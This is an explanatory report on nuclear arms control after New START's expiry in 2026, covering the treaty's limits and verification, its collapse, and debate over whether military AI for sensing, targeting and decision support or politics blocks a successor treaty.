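# Nuclear arms control after New START and the effect of military AI

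## What New START limited and where AI enters the problem

New START, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, capped the number of strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each keep deployed. Strategic weapons are roughly those that can reach one country from the other, and the treaty covered intercontinental missiles on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

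New START's ceilings were lower than those of earlier agreements. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and a 2002 treaty lowered the limit to 2,200, according to *New START at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties. Over the same period, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit.

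### What the treaty capped

Article II of the treaty, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a long-range missile, and it counted as deployed when it held one. The ceiling of 800, which included empty launchers, guarded against a sudden "break-out". Without it, a country could have stayed within the limit of 700 deployed while keeping hundreds of empty launchers, then loaded them faster than the other side could respond.

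New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on missiles, which are the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, shorter-range nuclear weapons or missile defences, and each government chose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

The table compares holdings on the day the treaty took effect with figures from the period when the data exchange broke down. The earlier figures come from Topychkanov, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, and the later ones from a law-journal survey, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

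| | Limit | US, Feb 2011 | US, Mar 2023 | Russia, Feb 2011 | Russia, Sept 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted as deployed | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,419 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 662 | 521 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

The United States made most of the cuts under New START. Russia was already below two of the three ceilings in 2011. Its last declaration put it one warhead under the limit, a narrow margin that mattered later, when the United States could no longer verify Russia's numbers.

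### How each side checked the other

Verification started from a shared database. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location, supplied site diagrams of its bases, and updated the figures twice a year. The updates gave the total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon moved, changed status or left a factory. These messages sometimes went out several times a day, according to *Resuming New START inspections must be a critical goal*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, a code that inspectors could match to its database entry.

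The notifications also helped US analysts decide where to point satellites. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant at Votkinsk and report again when the missile arrived, so the analysts could watch both ends of the journey.

On-site inspections tested whether the declarations were true. Each country could make up to 18 a year: ten at bases with deployed weapons, and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones or where the host had converted or eliminated weapons. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, note that the treaty was the first to provide for directly counting the warheads on a missile. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts at a base with deployed missiles declared how many re-entry vehicles each missile there carried, and the inspectors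 then picked one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, provided the number stayed visible.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, a single random pick would have a 10% chance of finding one, and ten independent picks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. Those odds would probably have discouraged a government from cheating on that scale, but a handful of extra warheads could easily have escaped notice.

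In addition to inspections, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote intelligence systems, known as national technical means. Article X barred each party from interfering with the other's systems and from using concealment that would defeat them. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, due to meet at least twice a year, handled disputes and ambiguities. The parties also exchanged flight data from up to five missile launches a year. By 1 February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 meetings of the commission.

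The treaty's verification measures depended on each other. An inspector's count was of little use without a declaration to compare it with. The U.S. State Department told Congress that declarations, notifications and inspections together provided information that national technical means alone could not.

### How it ended

Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to halt them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each had used only two of its 18 for the year. The official record suggests that access ended then. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Russia last gave notice of an inspection on 25 February 2020, and in August 2022 it refused one that the United States had requested. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*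 already gave a total of 328 inspections in 2020, the same as in February 2023. However, *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says at one point that President Vladimir Putin halted inspections in 2023.

In February 2021 Putin and President Joe Biden extended New START for five years, the most the treaty allowed. But PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* reported that the treaty's commission had last met in October 2021. Russia refused inspections, arguing that US travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming.

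On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but said it was not withdrawing. The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", which it called a fundamental change in circumstances since Russia signed the treaty. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits. The United States rejected the charges and called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data update in March and stopped sending notifications in June.

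Both governments said they would stay under the ceilings, but neither could check the other as it had before. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits during 2024. It also thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and it would not certify compliance. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads. From that level, returning one missile with two warheads to service would have put it over the limit.

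In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for one year after the treaty expired. The United States did not take up the offer. As of December 2026 the United States, Russia and China had opened no negotiations on new limits, even after their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

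With the treaty expired, both countries are now free to upload, or add stored warheads to missiles and bombers already deployed. All 400 deployed US land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. US submarine missiles carry four or five on average and have room for eight. If both countries loaded everything they could, each arsenal would nearly double. The federation considers that highly unlikely, partly because the work would take months or years and a full load would leave a submarine's crew with fewer options.

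### Why the limits left both sides able to retaliate

New START's limit of some 1,500 nuclear warheads for each country is based on a few ideas from deterrence theory.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. The better one country becomes at counterforce, the less the other can rely on its second strike. Strategic stability means that no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis.

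A simplified example shows how the make-up of a force affects stability. Two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 50 missiles. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. In a crisis, each government therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. *Good to Know*, from the political science website Good Authority, calls this the "use or lose" temptation that multiple-warhead missiles create. START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

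Arms controllers therefore came to value an opponent's ability to retaliate as well as their own country's. A government that is sure it could retaliate can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, and it gains little from building more weapons. In line with this thinking, the two parties agreed in New START's preamble that existing missile defences did not undermine the effectiveness of each other's offensive forces.

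The caps and the shared data also made planning easier. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates of Russian forces would widen into a range of possibilities, and commanders would then probably ask for more weapons. The ban on interfering with satellites gave each side some confidence that nobody was tampering with its attack-warning systems, so a fault in one was less likely to look like the start of a war.

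The numerical limits alone could not guarantee a second strike. The United States has about 450 silos, including 50 that it keeps empty but usable. A Russian force at the treaty's ceiling could have aimed two warheads at each silo and still had some 650 left under the treaty's counting rules. The United States relies mainly on its submarines at sea for its ability to retaliate, because an attacker has to find them before it can destroy them. Russia relies on submarines and on missiles that move by road.

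New START allowed this kind of hiding. Inspectors visited submarines at their bases, but the treaty did not require a navy to reveal where its submarines were on patrol. Article X's ban on concealment did not apply to "cover or concealment practices" at bases for land-based missiles. Each side could therefore learn how many weapons the other had without always knowing where they were. This arrangement works as long as the hidden forces stay hidden, which AI could affect.

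### Three military uses of AI

New START contained no provision on AI. Article V allowed both countries to modernise their forces, and the counting rules applied to missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, not to the sensors and software that support them. The negotiators recognised that things outside the caps could upset the balance, and the preamble mentions two of them, missile defences and long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Military AI could also upset the balance from outside the caps, in at least three ways.

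**Sensing** means finding objects in imagery and signals. Satellites collect far more pictures than human analysts can study, and software can search them for the shape of a vehicle or an aircraft. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives the example of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base where software detected and classified aircraft and helicopters in satellite radar images from 2020. Sensing could help a treaty by counting weapons that inspectors cannot visit, but it could also harm one by exposing weapons that their owner needs to keep hidden.

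**Targeting** means tracking those objects and assigning weapons to them. It is harder than sensing because mobile launchers may move after they are seen. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time. An attacker would have to link one sighting to the next, predict the launcher's movement and redirect a weapon in time. A government that believed an opponent could do this to its missiles would have reason to reject a low cap on warheads or refuse to share data about where it keeps them.

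**Decision support** software sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for human commanders. It fits within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The United States and Russia are both digitising their NC3 systems. Leaders who feared that such software might misread an exercise as an attack, or rush an opponent into a decision, might want larger or readier forces than a treaty would permit.

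Views differ on whether these uses of AI make new limits on US, Russian and perhaps Chinese nuclear forces harder to reach and keep. Some argue that they do, because governments that doubt their weapons can stay hidden will want more of them and will disclose less. Others attribute the deadlock mainly to politics, above all the war in Ukraine, China's refusal to join talks and disputes over missile defence, and think AI plays a small part. A more hopeful view is that AI and better satellites could make a treaty possible where inspectors are unwelcome. Some proposals would also bring military AI into the negotiations and limit some of its uses directly.

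## The case that AI makes limits harder to accept

A government that signs a cap on its nuclear weapons gives up the option of building more. It can accept that limit if enough of the weapons it keeps would survive an attack and could retaliate. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, gives Britain and France as examples in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). Neither has tried to match Russia's arsenal, because they need only enough surviving missiles to get through Moscow's defences.

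AI could upset that bargain by helping an opponent find mobile launchers and submarines. If fewer of a country's weapons would survive an attack, its government can build more, disclose less about where they are, or prepare to launch before the attacker's warheads land. A cap rules out building more, and secrecy conflicts with the declarations, notifications and inspections that New START relied on. Preparing to launch faster breaks no numerical limit, but it adds dangers in a crisis. A government that expects its forces to become easier to find therefore has a reason to refuse limits, even if it would welcome the savings.

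The reason grows stronger if AI also gives the opponent an edge in conventional war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that the weaker side may then rely more on its nuclear weapons. That would happen just as its arsenal became less safe.

### Why smaller arsenals can look dangerous

The best-known version of this argument comes from "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), an article by the US political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes three ways to protect an arsenal. A country can put its weapons in reinforced silos, move and hide them, or keep so many that an attacker cannot destroy them all.

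Lieber and Press argue that technology has weakened two of the three protections for nuclear forces, hardening and concealment. A warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Concealment was eroding too, because satellites, drones and ground sensors collected more data and computers processed it faster. Lieber and Press expected AI, among other technologies, to add to the effect. The remaining protection is having large numbers of weapons, which arms control reduces, so they conclude that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising.

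Equal nuclear cuts reduce the attacker's weapons as well as the victim's, but they protect the victim less if the attacker can also destroy nuclear sites with conventional weapons. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, accepts that equal cuts worked during the Cold War. Only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened nuclear sites then, and an attacker usually needed several for each site, so equal cuts removed more attacking power than targets. Accurate conventional weapons can increasingly destroy these sites too, and a nuclear treaty does not count them. In the earlier example of two countries with 100 single-warhead missiles each, the attacker ran out of missiles after destroying 50 silos. If it also had enough conventional missiles to destroy the other 50, equal nuclear caps would no longer protect the victim.

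The country with the best sensors and conventional weapons can propose deep nuclear cuts at little risk to itself, and the cuts would leave it fewer targets to hit. Lieber and Press expected countries that lag behind to resist such proposals, and those countries may well suspect the motive.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected early on, in *New Era or New Error?*, that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for extending the thesis to US missile submarines. If those submarines remain safe, the United States has much less reason to fear a cap than a country that depends on missiles in silos and on trucks.

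### Fear of a capability that does not yet exist

A government may refuse limits well before anyone can track its launchers. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) drew this point from three workshops that RAND, a US research organisation, held in 2017 with specialists in nuclear security and AI. They argue that a tracking system can be destabilising just because an opponent believes it works. A system that almost works might even be more dangerous than a working one.

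Some workshop participants thought that poor data and decoys would defeat even advanced AI in 2040. Others expected AI to work well enough to alarm an opponent, which would then feel pressure to strike first or expand its arsenal. The bargaining argument can hold whichever group is right, because a government cannot inspect its opponent's software and could lose all its forces if it wrongly assumes they are safe.

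Technology meant for one rival can also alarm others. Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China worry that the same technology could eventually threaten them. Promises about intentions would do little to reassure them. A country that can threaten an opponent's missiles gains leverage in a crisis without firing, so it has a reason to want the capability even if it never plans to attack.

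Early fears about military AI may be exaggerated. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes "hype periods" in which people think a new technology works better than it does, followed by periods in which they trust it too little. Negotiators who meet during a hype period could reject a cap because of a threat that later proves modest.

There is some evidence that governments respond to such fears, but less evidence that the fears make them reject treaties. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later invested in a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which carries many warheads. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders began to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive an attack. They see a similar motive behind Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater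 drone meant to get past US defences. But Russia signed and extended New START, and offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Its worries seem to have affected which weapons it built more than its willingness to accept numerical limits.

More recent assessments are mixed. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) finds that Washington and Moscow seem more confident of their second-strike capability than they were in the Cold War. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, but does not trace those gaps to AI tracking. China fits the argument better than Russia does because it has fewer weapons to lose, with an estimated 600 warheads. However, its officials say they are staying out of talks because their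 arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Horowitz concludes that militaries are too early in adopting AI for anyone to measure its effect on strategic stability.

### How many launchers would survive

An illustrative calculation shows why a modest gain in detection could matter so much. If a country hides 60 mobile launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, then on average 60 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*⁶⁰. The table gives the results for 60 and 120 launchers.

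| Chance of losing each launcher | Launchers | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 120 | 1.2 | 30% |

A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts each launcher's chance of survival from 5% to 1%. To get back to an average of three survivors, the country would need 300 launchers. In general, a government that wants *R* launchers to survive on average, each with a survival chance of *s*, needs *R*/*s* of them, so it needs five times as many if *s* falls by a factor of five.

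A treaty that capped the country at 60 launchers would rule out this remedy. The country could still add warheads to its existing missiles if the treaty left room for them, and RAND thinks Russia may do so now because that is faster and cheaper than building new systems. Extra warheads make each surviving missile more destructive but don't make it more likely that any missile survives.

An equal cap on the attacker would not necessarily help. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker needs three large submarine-launched warheads to be confident of destroying one mobile launcher, if they arrive ten minutes after it was last sighted. Destroying sixty launchers would take 180 warheads, about 12% of the 1,550 that New START allowed. A cap would have to be very low to leave the attacker short of warheads, and it would still not cover conventional weapons.

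How much the 55% matters depends on how certain retaliation has to be. At 0.99 there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 60 launchers survives, and an attacker might lose one or more cities. Press uses "optimists" for people who think that risk is enough to deter an attack. "Pessimists" want retaliation to be assured even against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. He observes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have taken the pessimistic view of their own forces. China was the exception for years, but has since begun to build an assured second strike. Pessimistic governments would be uncomfortable even with the 5% in the first row.

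Building more launchers helps much only at some levels of detection. If the attacker destroyed each launcher with probability 0.999, the chance that none survived would be 94% with 60 launchers and 89% with 120, so doubling the force would make little difference. Gottemoeller expects a situation close to this eventually, in which each new missile is vulnerable as soon as a country deploys it. She suggests that governments might then negotiate a solution. On this reasoning, AI gives governments the strongest motive to refuse a cap when detection is good but still imperfect.

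The assumption that launchers survive independently of one another favors the defender. All 60 might use the same camouflage, follow the same routines or rely on the same radio network, and an attacker who learned to exploit one of these could find them all. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding all the launchers and a 5% chance of finding none. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance that none survives rises from 5% to 95%, and doubling the force would not reduce it.

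In a milder and more realistic case, there is a 5% chance that the attacker has found a flaw that exposes every launcher, and otherwise the first row of the table applies. The chance that none survives is then about 9% with 60 launchers and just over 5% with 120. Building more launchers could not bring it below 5%. Shared failures can also affect the attacker. A single jammed satellite or fooled algorithm could leave most of the launchers intact, so an attacker would have to weigh the possibility of full retaliation.

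Soviet missile submarines are an example of the danger to the defender. According to Press, during parts of the Cold War the United States was trailing every one that was at sea, and Moscow often did not know how vulnerable they were. More submarines of the same kind would have protected the Soviet Union less than its planners thought.

### Fixed numbers and changing software

New START lasted 15 years, including its extension. A government signing a similar treaty would have to judge whether its forces could survive under the treaty's limits at the end of the term as well as at the start. In 2021 Gottemoeller thought the major nuclear powers might lose the ability to hide their forces in 20 or 25 years, between 2041 and 2046. A 15-year treaty signed in 2027 would expire in 2042, within that period.

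Geist and Lohn's workshops were based on the assumption that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because militaries buy equipment slowly, but that AI could advance much faster. An attacker might therefore get better at finding an opponent's nuclear forces by running new software on data from its existing satellites, while the defender would need years to build more launchers or submarines. Governments can observe an opponent's satellite launches but have no comparable way to detect its software updates.

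The number of sensors is also growing. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments operated fewer than 500 satellites in the 1990s, while SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000 in orbit. Most of SpaceX's satellites carry communications, so the figure reflects the lower cost of reaching orbit more than the number of cameras there. To act on a sighting, attackers also still need suitable missiles and communications links, which improve more slowly than software.

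Caps can lose support for reasons unrelated to AI. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called New START's 2010 limits "no longer relevant in 2026", referring to another country's growing arsenal. Warheads and silos take years to build, and other governments can often see the construction. But a large improvement in AI's ability to detect nuclear forces could come with much less warning.

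New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice, which offered some protection against such a surprise. But a country that withdrew would still need years to build new launchers, unless it had kept spare ones or a working production line. A shorter treaty or scheduled reviews would reduce the risk of being bound by an outdated limit, but would also give up some of the predictability that makes limits worth having.

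### Hiding better instead of building more

A country can also restore its second strike without breaking a cap by making each launcher harder to find. In the example, cutting the attacker's success rate from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles each launcher's chance of survival. The chance that none of the 60 survives falls to about 0.2%, the same as if the country had built 60 more. Cutting the success rate from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers that chance from 55% to 30%.

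A government can make its launchers harder to find by moving them more often, spreading them over a larger area or having them travel among decoys. It can also try to fool the software that searches for them. Some of the AI specialists at the RAND workshops thought that most machine-learning systems would remain open to manipulation, so that a government confident it could deceive such systems could trust its second strike again. Press doubts that this weakness will last, because algorithms improve as they train on more data about real launchers and submarines. He adds that even those who expect deception to work concede that commanders will feel less sure of their forces.

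Press recommends a varied nuclear force because one weakness could expose every weapon of the same type. An attacker facing silos, mobile missiles, submarines and bombers must solve several problems at about the same time, and a breakthrough against one type would leave the others intact. A cap like New START's need not prevent this variety, since a government could have replaced some silos with mobile launchers without exceeding the ceilings. Press thinks the United States can keep a secure force of modest size without a major build-up or a policy of launching on warning. His argument therefore applies more to deep cuts and equal numbers than to limits in general.

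Lieber and Press (2023) also argue, in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, that the United States might avoid a new arms competition by rethinking its nuclear missions, including its ban on deliberately targeting civilians. Threatening cities takes fewer warheads than threatening hundreds of silos, so a smaller surviving force would be enough, but there is an obvious moral objection to targeting civilians.

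Hiding forces better is a good substitute for building more of them if a country can keep up with its opponent's search methods. The country needs sensors and software good enough to test its own concealment, and it has to change how it hides its forces about as quickly as the opponent updates its algorithms. The United States probably meets these conditions, and Russia and China may. A country far behind in AI might not know that its camouflage had stopped working. Partly for this reason, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sees a large lead in AI as the main danger.

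The treaty also has to let each side hide some of its nuclear forces. New START did so for submarines on patrol and, to a degree, for land-based missiles at their bases. Rules that made counting by satellite easier, by confining launchers to small areas or banning decoys, would make those forces harder to hide.

A treaty could also protect launchers by keeping the attacker's weapons at a distance. In the RAND model, a mobile launcher is much easier to destroy from close range, because it has less time to move after the last sighting. Geist and Lohn therefore propose verifiable agreements not to base such weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Such an agreement would make a cap easier to accept, although it would do little about missile submarines, which can approach a coast unseen.

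## The case that politics, not AI, blocks a new treaty

A simpler explanation for the deadlock is that the three governments disagree about which countries and weapons a treaty should cover, and trust each other too little to settle the dispute. On this view, they would have failed to replace New START even if no military had ever used AI. The diplomatic record since September 2025 mostly supports this explanation, but it tests some parts of the AI argument better than others.

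### Putin's offer and the end of the treaty

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include a return to inspections, and Putin warned that US plans for missile interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. Trump at first called the proposal a "good idea", but the Russian Foreign Ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

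New START expired the next day. Trump wrote on social media that US experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. On 6 February DiNanno, the under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States wanted a treaty that took account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including new types, and addressed the growth of China's arsenal. He added that the United States had nuclear weapons in reserve and could deploy them if the president ordered it. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered the same day that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He urged the United States to accept Putin's offer.

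US and Russian representatives had meanwhile discussed a more modest arrangement in Abu Dhabi, reportedly an informal understanding to respect the limits for six months while arms control talks resumed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode from 7 February, called it a "handshake deal" and saw little agreement on what a later treaty would look like. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the discussions. US officials did not confirm them and later denied that any informal agreement existed, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

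Only a Russian promise remained. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In late September DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Satellite images would probably have shown new launchers, but they might not have revealed extra warheads, because a missile's nose cone hides them and nobody was inspecting.

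### Months without negotiations

In June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Moscow had noticed US signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability. A full dialogue would still require certain conditions, including a change in US policy towards Russia, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on US readiness to use its reserve nuclear capability, Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reported. DiNanno had spoken of such a reserve in February.

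The six months discussed in Abu Dhabi would have ended in early August. By then, a source had told the business daily Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Trump revived the subject in September by proposing three-way arms control talks at a meeting with Xi Jinping. Asked about the idea on 28 September, Peskov said that talks should have resumed "yesterday", the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *В Кремле призвали возобновить переговоры по контролю над вооружениями* (2026). He expected any negotiations to be long and to need experts.

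On 15 October Trump said the United States was already holding talks with Russia and China aimed at denuclearisation (CNA, *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation*, 2026). Five days later Ryabkov said Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control dialogue with the United States (РИА Новости, *Рябков*, 2026). Trump may have been counting conversations between leaders as talks. No government had announced a delegation, an agenda or a draft text.

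Peskov's eagerness and Ryabkov's refusal are compatible. By calling for talks, the Kremlin could blame the United States for their absence, while the Foreign Ministry kept its political conditions for starting them. Russia could do both whether or not it worried about AI.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Höller (2026) reports in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* that the Trump administration surprised many observers by pressing for discussion of nuclear reductions at Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Putin met there on 19 November for less than an hour and a half. In a joint "declaration toward peace", they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not agree on any limits or announce plans to negotiate them.

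Croucher (2026) points out in a scathing commentary, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin himself said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

Reducing nuclear risks usually means steps such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. These can make an accidental war less likely, but they don't limit how many weapons each country can build. Governments can agree on them without settling whose weapons count or letting anyone inspect a base. Successful talks on such steps would therefore be little evidence that the three countries could accept a cap.

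The three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, when they also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

On the flight home, Trump told Reuters that limiting nuclear weapons was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*. He said Xi agreed with the concept, but that it was hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half of them. Trump was describing deep cuts, whereas Putin's offer would have required only that both countries stay where they were. Trump seemed less troubled by verification. Asked before the summit whether he would propose inspections, he replied, "I think it's fine."

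The day after the summit, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*). Ryabkov said the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries (РИА Новости, 2026, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*). With no negotiations under way in December, the Arms Control Association proposed that all three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to upload warheads while the United States and Russia work on a successor treaty.

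### What each government wants

The main US complaints about New START are that its limits did not apply to China, whose arsenal has grown, and that they left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which DiNanno said put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". But the US position on China has shifted. In January 2026 Trump told the *New York Times* that China should be part of a new agreement but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". In February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States had proposed multilateral talks. In November the US ambassador to NATO raised the possibility of a treaty with all the nuclear powers, according to РИА Новости's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Each additional country that the United States insists on including can block an agreement.

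Any formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. That would require support from both parties, even after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections.

China says it is staying out because its arsenal is much smaller. Shen said that the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to make cuts first. An equal cap would be hard to agree on. A cap of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal of about 600 warheads, which the United States wants to prevent. A cap of 600 would require a country at New START's ceiling to remove 950 deployed warheads, or 61% of them. Unequal caps could avoid both problems, but China would have to accept a permanently smaller force.

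The United States and China also distrust each other. In February US officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 and trying to hide it. The international monitoring network had detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test. The head of the organisation that runs the network said their cause could not be determined from the data, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to investigate such a claim, but it has not entered into force.

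Russia has at least three objections, one of which is to US missile defence. A country that expects to retaliate with only a few surviving missiles has to worry that interceptors might stop them. If a treaty capped missiles but not interceptors, the United States could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate without violating the treaty.

Russia also objects to US policy towards it, especially over Ukraine. It cited US support for Ukraine when it suspended New START in 2023, and in June 2026 Ryabkov was still asking for a change in US policy.

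Russia also wants Britain and France taken into account. In October Peskov said that the talks were a matter for Russia and the United States, but that the two could not ignore the European arsenals (РИА Новости, *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности*, 2026). Britain and France are US allies and together have roughly 500 warheads, so Russia argues that equality with the United States alone would leave it behind NATO. Neither Britain nor France has agreed to join such talks.

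### Objections older than military AI

Most of these disputes are much older than the current interest in military AI, as the table shows.

| Objection | Earlier example | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France (Russia) | Soviet negotiators wanted to count their missiles in talks in the early 1980s | Moscow dropped the demand and signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 |
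| Missile defence (Russia) | The Reykjavik summit broke down over it in 1986 | The two countries signed START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 |
| Russia's shorter-range weapons (US) | The US Senate called for talks on them when it approved New START in 2010 | New START took effect without limits on them |
| China's absence (US) | The first Trump administration tried to bring China into talks in 2020 | Biden and Putin extended New START without China in 2021 |

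The examples show that governments did not need AI to raise these objections and have repeatedly set them aside. The age of the objections alone therefore cannot explain why governments now refuse to set them aside, so something else must have changed.

The war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up could plausibly explain the deadlock even without AI. The war damaged the US-Russian working relationship that inspections and a consultative commission depend on. China had perhaps 250 warheads when Obama and Medvedev signed New START, and has more than doubled that number since.

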